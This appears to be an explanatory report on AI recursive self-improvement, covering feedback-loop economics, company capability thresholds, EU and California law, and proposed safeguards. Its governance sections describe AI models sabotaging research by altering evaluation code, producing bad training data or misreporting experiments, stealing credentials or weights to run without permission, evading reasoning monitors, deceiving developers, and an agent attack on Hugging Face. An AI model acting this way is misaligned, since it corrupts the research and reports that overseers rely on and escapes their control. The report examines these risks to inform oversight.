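If $r$ is exactly 1, efficiency keeps doubling at regular intervals. If $r$ is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and if it is below 1, each takes longer. The table shows how long successive doublings would take if the first took 12 months and $\lambda$ were 1:

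| $r$ | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 14.3 | 17.0 | 20.2 | 57 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| 1.9 | 12 months | 8.6 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 0.6 |

Small differences in $r$ therefore lead to very different futures, and nobody has measured $r$ well. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, attribute the disagreement among experts to a lack of strong evidence. Their estimates fall on both sides of 1. For language models, they used the number of published papers on language processing as a stand-in for the number of researchers, which leaves out work in other parts of AI that also improved language models. If that outside work grew faster than the count of papers, the estimate of $r$ is too high.

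Past values may also be a poor guide if the number of researchers grows but computing power does not. Laboratories' computing power grew alongside their staff, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from larger experiments.

### Are the feedback loops strong enough?

Cunningham and eight other economists drop the assumption that AI does all the research and ask how strong the feedback is now. They avoid the term RSI and look for "self-sustaining acceleration", which corresponds to the third claim. Their model follows a loop. Research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems add to research effort. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%. The loop sustains an acceleration if the product of the three is above 1:

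$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term is the same return to research as before. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ measures how much efficiency adds to capability. They estimate it at 6.5 using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. This means that tripling efficiency raises a model's ECI score by about seven points. The middle term, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, measures how much each extra point adds to research effort. There is almost no direct evidence on it, so they calculate how large it would have to be, about 15% per point.

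They compare this threshold with a rough estimate of the actual value. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out with Anthropic's first coding agent in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear advantage. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. At that rate, in a simplified round-by-round version of the model, an initial tripling of efficiency would lead to further gains of about 1.9, 1.4 and 1.2 times, so the effect would fade.

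Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be getting stronger. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and researchers' labour is only one input to research, so the true average may be well below 9%. But that average covers 16 points, and the latest models may add much more per point than earlier ones did.

The threshold is just as uncertain. The threefold annual growth in algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 study of pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth for the whole training process. Using tenfold in their formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9%. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing much faster than threefold,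 the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. The calculation is most useful for showing which numbers to measure.

Even a loop that passes the test might do so only for a while. Suppose training a model requires two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. As that process needs fewer resources, the other accounts for nearly all the resources used, and progress slows again. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary speedup a growth spurt. They also expect AI to speed up work whose results a program can check, such as optimising code, before work whose results are harder to check. AI could then rapidly get better at improving its own training while improving more slowly at most other jobs.

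### The case for an explosion

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for concern. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress in months or less. This is a looser definition than that of Cunningham and colleagues, who reserve the term for capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time.

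Hinton and his co-authors mainly argue that developers can make copies of AI systems that do research. Only a few thousand people work on the most advanced models today. Full automation could add the equivalent of millions more researchers, who would all improve whenever the underlying model did. 董 reports their figures in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*. They cite central estimates of $r$ between about 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If AI took over all of the research and $r$ stayed in that range, progress could become ten times faster within about 18 months.

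Those conditions are demanding. The paper acknowledges that hardware limits, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). It argues for preparing early even if an explosion is unlikely, because one could leave governments very little time to react.

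Anthropic expects that Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering, Axios reports. This is the best answer to the bottleneck calculation, which limits the speed-up to fivefold because a fifth of the work is unchanged. If AI sped up that fifth too, the limit would no longer apply. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (May 2026) put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. That forecast is about how much of the work AI will do, so even if it is correct, $r$ could be above or below 1.

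In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues add an economic loop in which better AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if automation spreads to more tasks fast enough.

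Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that such models make infinite growth look too easy. Each round of improvement takes time, because people or AI systems must design, train and test each new system before it can contribute. Growth can become infinite only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. In the table's bottom row, the tenth doubling takes about 19 days, while training a large model from scratch currently takes months. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, so his objection still allows for very rapid acceleration.

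### The case for a slowdown

Millions of copies of AI researchers would still have to share the available chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of its products. If the number of researchers grew a thousandfold and the supply of chips for experiments stayed the same, each researcher could run a thousandth as many experiments. The agents would also need chips to run on. Better researchers would waste fewer experiments, and Forethought's researchers think there are ways around this bottleneck. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace experimental computing, but their results were inconclusive.

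Agents may also be taking the easiest gains first. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples and leaves the rest to people. METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% took about 16 hours of human work. Six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, started from a version that people had already optimised heavily and made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Later models may do better, but this is a fair test of whether agents can keep finding improvements after the easy ones are gone.

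If Naam is right that benchmarks overstate what agents can do, a capability index could rise faster and faster while research that depends on judgement hardly sped up. The weak papers in Kirgis and colleagues' test fit this view.

Whitfill and Cunningham consider most of these obstacles in their note for METR. They do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That seems right, since there is currently only weak evidence that the loop would be sustained or that one of these limits will stop it.

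### What would tell the views apart?

A faster pace of new releases would not settle the question, because companies are also spending more on staff and chips. Other observations would be more informative:

| What to measure | If the loop sustains itself | If bottlenecks dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Gains in efficiency, after allowing for growth in chips and staff | Each doubling takes less time | Doublings soon take longer again |
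| What agents spend on each further 1% gain | Stays level or falls with each new model | Rises as the easy gains run out |
| Time from one model generation to the next | Keeps shrinking | Levels off at the time that training and experiments take |
| Share of important ideas that come from AI | Rises along with its share of the code | Stays low while AI writes nearly all the code |

The test in the first row is the most direct, but outsiders cannot run it well. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and estimates of how much computing went into each model have been unreliable since 2024. No public figures show how much of their research budgets companies spend on running AI agents. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending, how fast their models improve and how much of the research AI does.

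Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies also run experiments in which research teams get randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, with AI agents supplying the labour to keep costs down. If extra agents helped even teams with few chips, the computing bottleneck would look less serious. A randomised trial could also give some teams the newest model and others the previous one, to measure the missing middle term of the formula. The cheapest suggestion is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

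## What rules apply when AI helps to build its successor?

A bank in the European Union that builds its loan model with AutoML has the same legal duties as a bank whose engineers design the model by hand. The EU AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk because of their purpose, regardless of how they are built. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The bank is therefore the provider of its loan model, even if AutoML selected every part of it.

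Article 14 of the Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and they should know about the danger of automation bias. For the bank, this might mean a screen that shows which details lowered an applicant's score and lets the loan officer approve the loan anyway. The bank also has to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

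The Act mostly exempts research and testing done before a system goes into use, so it places few requirements on the search itself. But the provider must document the system's main design choices, the reasons for them and what the system is meant to optimise. If the bank writes only that the model had the highest validation score, it has explained how it found the model but not why that score was the right one to use. The bank would do well to record the search space, the score and the leading candidates it rejected.

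These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force in July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending. For AI built into products that already need safety approval, the new date is 2 August 2028.

The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include using a coding agent to help train the next language model. The most specific limits on that work come from frameworks that AI companies wrote for themselves.

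### The companies' own thresholds

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards while developing it. An internal group of safety leaders reviews the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

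For AI self-improvement, OpenAI's 2025 framework defines High as an effect, relative to 2024, equal to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". Critical means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it by either a "superhuman research scientist agent" or several months of sustained progress at a rate that delivers a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

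Anthropic and Google DeepMind define their thresholds differently:

| Company | Threshold based on the pace of progress | Threshold based on what a model can do | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Critical: five times the 2024 pace for several months | High: a mid-career engineer's help for every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research scientist | GPT-6.2 Astra is at High |
| Anthropic | Twice the earlier pace, with AI responsible for a substantial part of the gain | Could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | Pace threshold met, based on expected progress |
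| Google DeepMind (2025 version) | Progress substantially faster than in the past because of AI | Could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | No significant acceleration found for Gemini 4 Argon |

The same speedup could therefore cross one company's threshold and not another's. If AI tripled the pace of progress everywhere, Anthropic would be well past its threshold, but OpenAI would still be short of the pace it set for its Critical threshold.

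### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that none of its GPT-5.6 models reached the High level for AI self-improvement. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers two models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is at the High level and GPT-6.2 Sol is below it, although both have the same ratings for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI calls Astra its first "externally released" model at this level, which does not rule out an earlier unreleased one.

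OpenAI used five tests, which Mowshowitz lists in his review of the card:

- finding out why a real OpenAI experiment failed, from its code and logs
- writing a kernel that runs faster on an OpenAI chip and gives the same output
- cutting the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy (NanoGPT)
- improving a trained model at a given task within a fixed budget
- building a predictive model from competition data, as in traditional AutoML.

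Mowshowitz calls the jump in the NanoGPT results huge. Astra was only slightly ahead of Sol on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but the two differed clearly on several other tests. The different ratings therefore reflect differences on particular kinds of work more than a large gap in general ability.

The results of these tasks can be checked by a program or against a known answer, and agents are strongest at such work. The threshold, however, concerns how much a model helps researchers in practice, which OpenAI has to judge from the task results. Mowshowitz considers the tests good enough if OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the model. According to OpenAI's internal figures, agents succeeded at nearly half of short research tasks, which makes the High rating plausible.

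OpenAI's main worry at this level is that a model could corrupt research that later decisions depend on. For example, it could change evaluation code, generate bad training data or give researchers a misleading account of an experiment. The corrupted research might look ordinary and pass both automatic checks and human review, then weaken the safety measures on the next model. An agent could also obtain passwords or copies of model weights and run without permission.

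In response, OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and contained models more strictly during internal training and evaluation. Monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they have access to both a model's actions and its written reasoning. Mowshowitz doubts this would be enough when it matters most, because Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

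OpenAI's framework requires High safeguards before deployment. That timing suits dangers that arise when customers get access to a model, but a model that speeds up research can do so inside the company for months before any customer sees it. The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI would have to announce the change and show that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

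### How Anthropic met its threshold

Anthropic announced in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus (the byline includes a bot, but the article quotes the filings directly). On 2 November Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had met it, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website.

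One day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model, while the later one is about where the company's research is heading. Under the policy, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two years did before. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the gain, and the trend must seem likely to bring still faster progress if it continues.

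The measured pace of progress was very close to the threshold of a doubling. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's estimate that progress was 1.88 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28. When Anthropic refitted the trend 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher. The gap between 1.88 and 2 is about six weeks of progress a year at the old pace. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic could not rule out a doubling on this evidence and should have treated Mythos 5.2 as having reached the threshold. He seems right about the uncertainty. Anthropic could have decided in advance whether an uncertain result should count as reaching the threshold.

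Outside reviewers did not fully agree either. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures behind Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had publicly described the factor as less than 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the later evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

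Including expectations in the rule makes sense because benchmark results reveal acceleration late. Suppose a capability index normally rises by one point a month, each score can be off by two points, and the pace doubles. The extra progress would take two months to equal the possible error in one score, and the research behind it would have been done even earlier. But outsiders cannot check an expectation as they can check a score. Anthropic kept METR from publishing its forecasts for future models, and the filing does not give the size or date of the expected acceleration.

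The policy lists steps for Anthropic to take at the threshold but does not require it to stop. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI-development activity and have AI search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment. The policy makes stronger recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

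Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to stop training at certain thresholds unless it could be certain the AI would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It replaced this rule with more flexible responses, partly because an executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments while "competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy includes a published safety roadmap and outside review of risk reports, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the policy a plan of action because Anthropic can change it at any time, though he says its stronger features include the points at which senior executives, the board and an independent trust can block a large advance.

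### What the law requires inside an AI company

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks to society. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code's safety chapter requires them to consider the risk of losing control over a model, and lists the ability to automate AI research as one capability that could contribute to that risk. Companies that sign the code give the EU's AI Office a safety report on each model they release.

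These duties apply only if a provider places a model on the European market. A recital, which guides how courts read the Act, suggests that they do not cover a model used purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could argue that this exempts an unreleased model that only does AI research, but a regulator could answer that the research is essential to the company's next product.

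California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, directly covers companies' internal use of their own AI models. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, catastrophic risks from this internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months.

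The law gives the companies' own thresholds some legal force by requiring each company to comply with the framework it publishes. A company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

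SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 injured nobody, so it would probably count only under the deception provision. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is largely similar but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

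None of the three sets of rules requires a company to report how much of its research AI does, sets a pace of progress at which development must stop, or makes a company get permission before a new model starts work on its successor. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A steady doubling in the pace of research would not count as such an incident, even if it made one more likely. ETV Bharat reports that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

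According to EconoTimes, some Californian non-profits filed a court complaint in November 2026 against companies from five groups of AI developers. They want the court to bar more capable systems and to prohibit AI systems from conducting or directing research into such systems on their own.

### Reporting how much of the research AI does

The least intrusive proposal is to make companies report on automation. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) identify three figures that companies do not systematically disclose: how much of their research is automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, and how much of their models' improvement comes from AI's ideas. Chan and colleagues, whose group includes OpenAI's chief scientist, ask for similar reports. With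 these figures, a regulator could watch for the loop described in the previous section without first deciding how strong it is.

But the companies would be measuring themselves. Anthropic's 26% figure for work that Claude leads depends on Claude's own ratings, and OpenAI's success rates depend on an AI classifier. Two companies with the same working practices could report very different numbers. A regulator could set standard definitions and audit a sample of projects. Of RAND's three figures, computing power is probably the easiest to audit, since companies already log which jobs run on their chips. The origin of ideas will be the hardest, since some ideas now come from conversations between researchers and agents.

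Companies also fear that detailed figures would help their rivals. This is a good reason to keep some numbers out of public reports, but a weak one for withholding them from a regulator, since California already receives summaries of internal risk in confidence.

Sarma and colleagues look for policies that would work reasonably well whether AI progress is fast or slow. Security is a natural candidate. Research agents have the same access to a company's code, data and models as a trusted employee, so an attacker who took over one could subtly influence future systems. Limiting what each agent can reach would slow some research down. A company still has reason to accept this delay even if AI progress never accelerates, because the same limits protect it against human spies and ordinary mistakes.

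### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with access to its staff, internal data and unreleased models, and reports what it finds. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators, and in October it agreed that METR would assess its models and safety practices. METR's separate 11-week review of Anthropic's research pace suggests what such access can achieve. Outsiders could not have calculated the factor of 1.97, because it came from the private version of the risk report.

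Anthropic still decides what the public may read. Its worry about giving other developers a roadmap is a reasonable argument for withholding technical methods, but a less convincing one for withholding forecasts of when the company will cross its own safety threshold. A public body could receive the full report, or the evaluator could have the right to say whether the redactions change its conclusions.

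Evaluators also depend on the companies they evaluate. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, according to an Associated Press report that NewsBreak republished. But AI companies give it model access and usage credits, which it also uses for its own research. A company that dislikes a report could decline to invite the evaluator back. A law requiring companies to admit evaluators would remove that threat, particularly if companies could not choose the evaluators.

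### A safety case before each large training run

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long had to write them. A similar rule for AI would require a company to explain, before a large training run, how it would contain the new model, detect sabotage and decide when to stop. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework already provides for safety case reviews before external releases, and before large-scale internal use when a model reaches its thresholds for AI research. A rule for training runs would move the review earlier, when the company has spent less money and can change its plans more easily.

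At that point, however, the model does not exist, so the case has to rest on predictions and on evidence from earlier models. An argument carried over from one model to the next can also weaken without anyone noticing. In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic updated an existing argument about the risk of misalignment claim by claim. It accepted that the model's greater abilities weakened two supporting claims, but held that other evidence was strong enough to support its conclusion. Mowshowitz mostly agrees for this model but fears that the method could keep an argument in use after it stops being credible, since each change looks small. Companies could reduce this danger by writing down beforehand which test results would defeat the argument and by having outsiders rebuild it from scratch every few models.

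The main drawback is delay. Anthropic has shown that it can tolerate some delay by moving the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Amodei said the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during that time. We can infer little from the number about how serious the issues were, but it suggests that the company had useful safety work that staff had lacked time to do.

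### A speed limit on the loop

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced a waiting period for new models. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at developing later models. Anthropic can still use older models for that research during the wait. The Straits Times, in a longer version of the same Reuters report, adds that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic may lengthen its own over time.

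The required wait limits how often one model can help to build the next. A 14-day wait allows this at most 26 times a year, a 60-day wait six times, and a 90-day wait four times. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. At that rate, a 14-day wait would delay each model's contribution to its successor but rarely prevent it. A 60-day wait would often last until the next model was ready, which would reduce these contributions far more.

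The short wait may therefore change little at the current pace, and part of it may overlap with testing that Anthropic would do anyway. It would matter more if new models arrived every few weeks, because people would otherwise have no time to examine one before it began shaping the next. Anthropic would also have to define which models advance the frontier and which research counts as capability work. An agent that makes training code more reliable, for example, could help with both safety and speed.

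Competition is the strongest reason to expect companies to keep such waits short. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. He also notes that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down further only if the rest of the industry does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) therefore proposes principles for legislation as well as voluntary steps. A legal waiting period would bind all companies in a country, so none would lose ground to a domestic rival by complying.

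A domestic limit would not bind companies abroad, which is the argument for international coordination. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's earlier call to slow down, The Indian Express reports, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, opposed it. Even if governments agreed on a limit, they would find it hard to verify. Inspectors can see a data centre and estimate how many chips it holds, but they can't easily tell from outside whether a new model is using those chips to design its successor or to answer customers. Governments could trust each other to comply only if inspectors had access to the companies' records of what the chips were running, or if evaluators worked on site.
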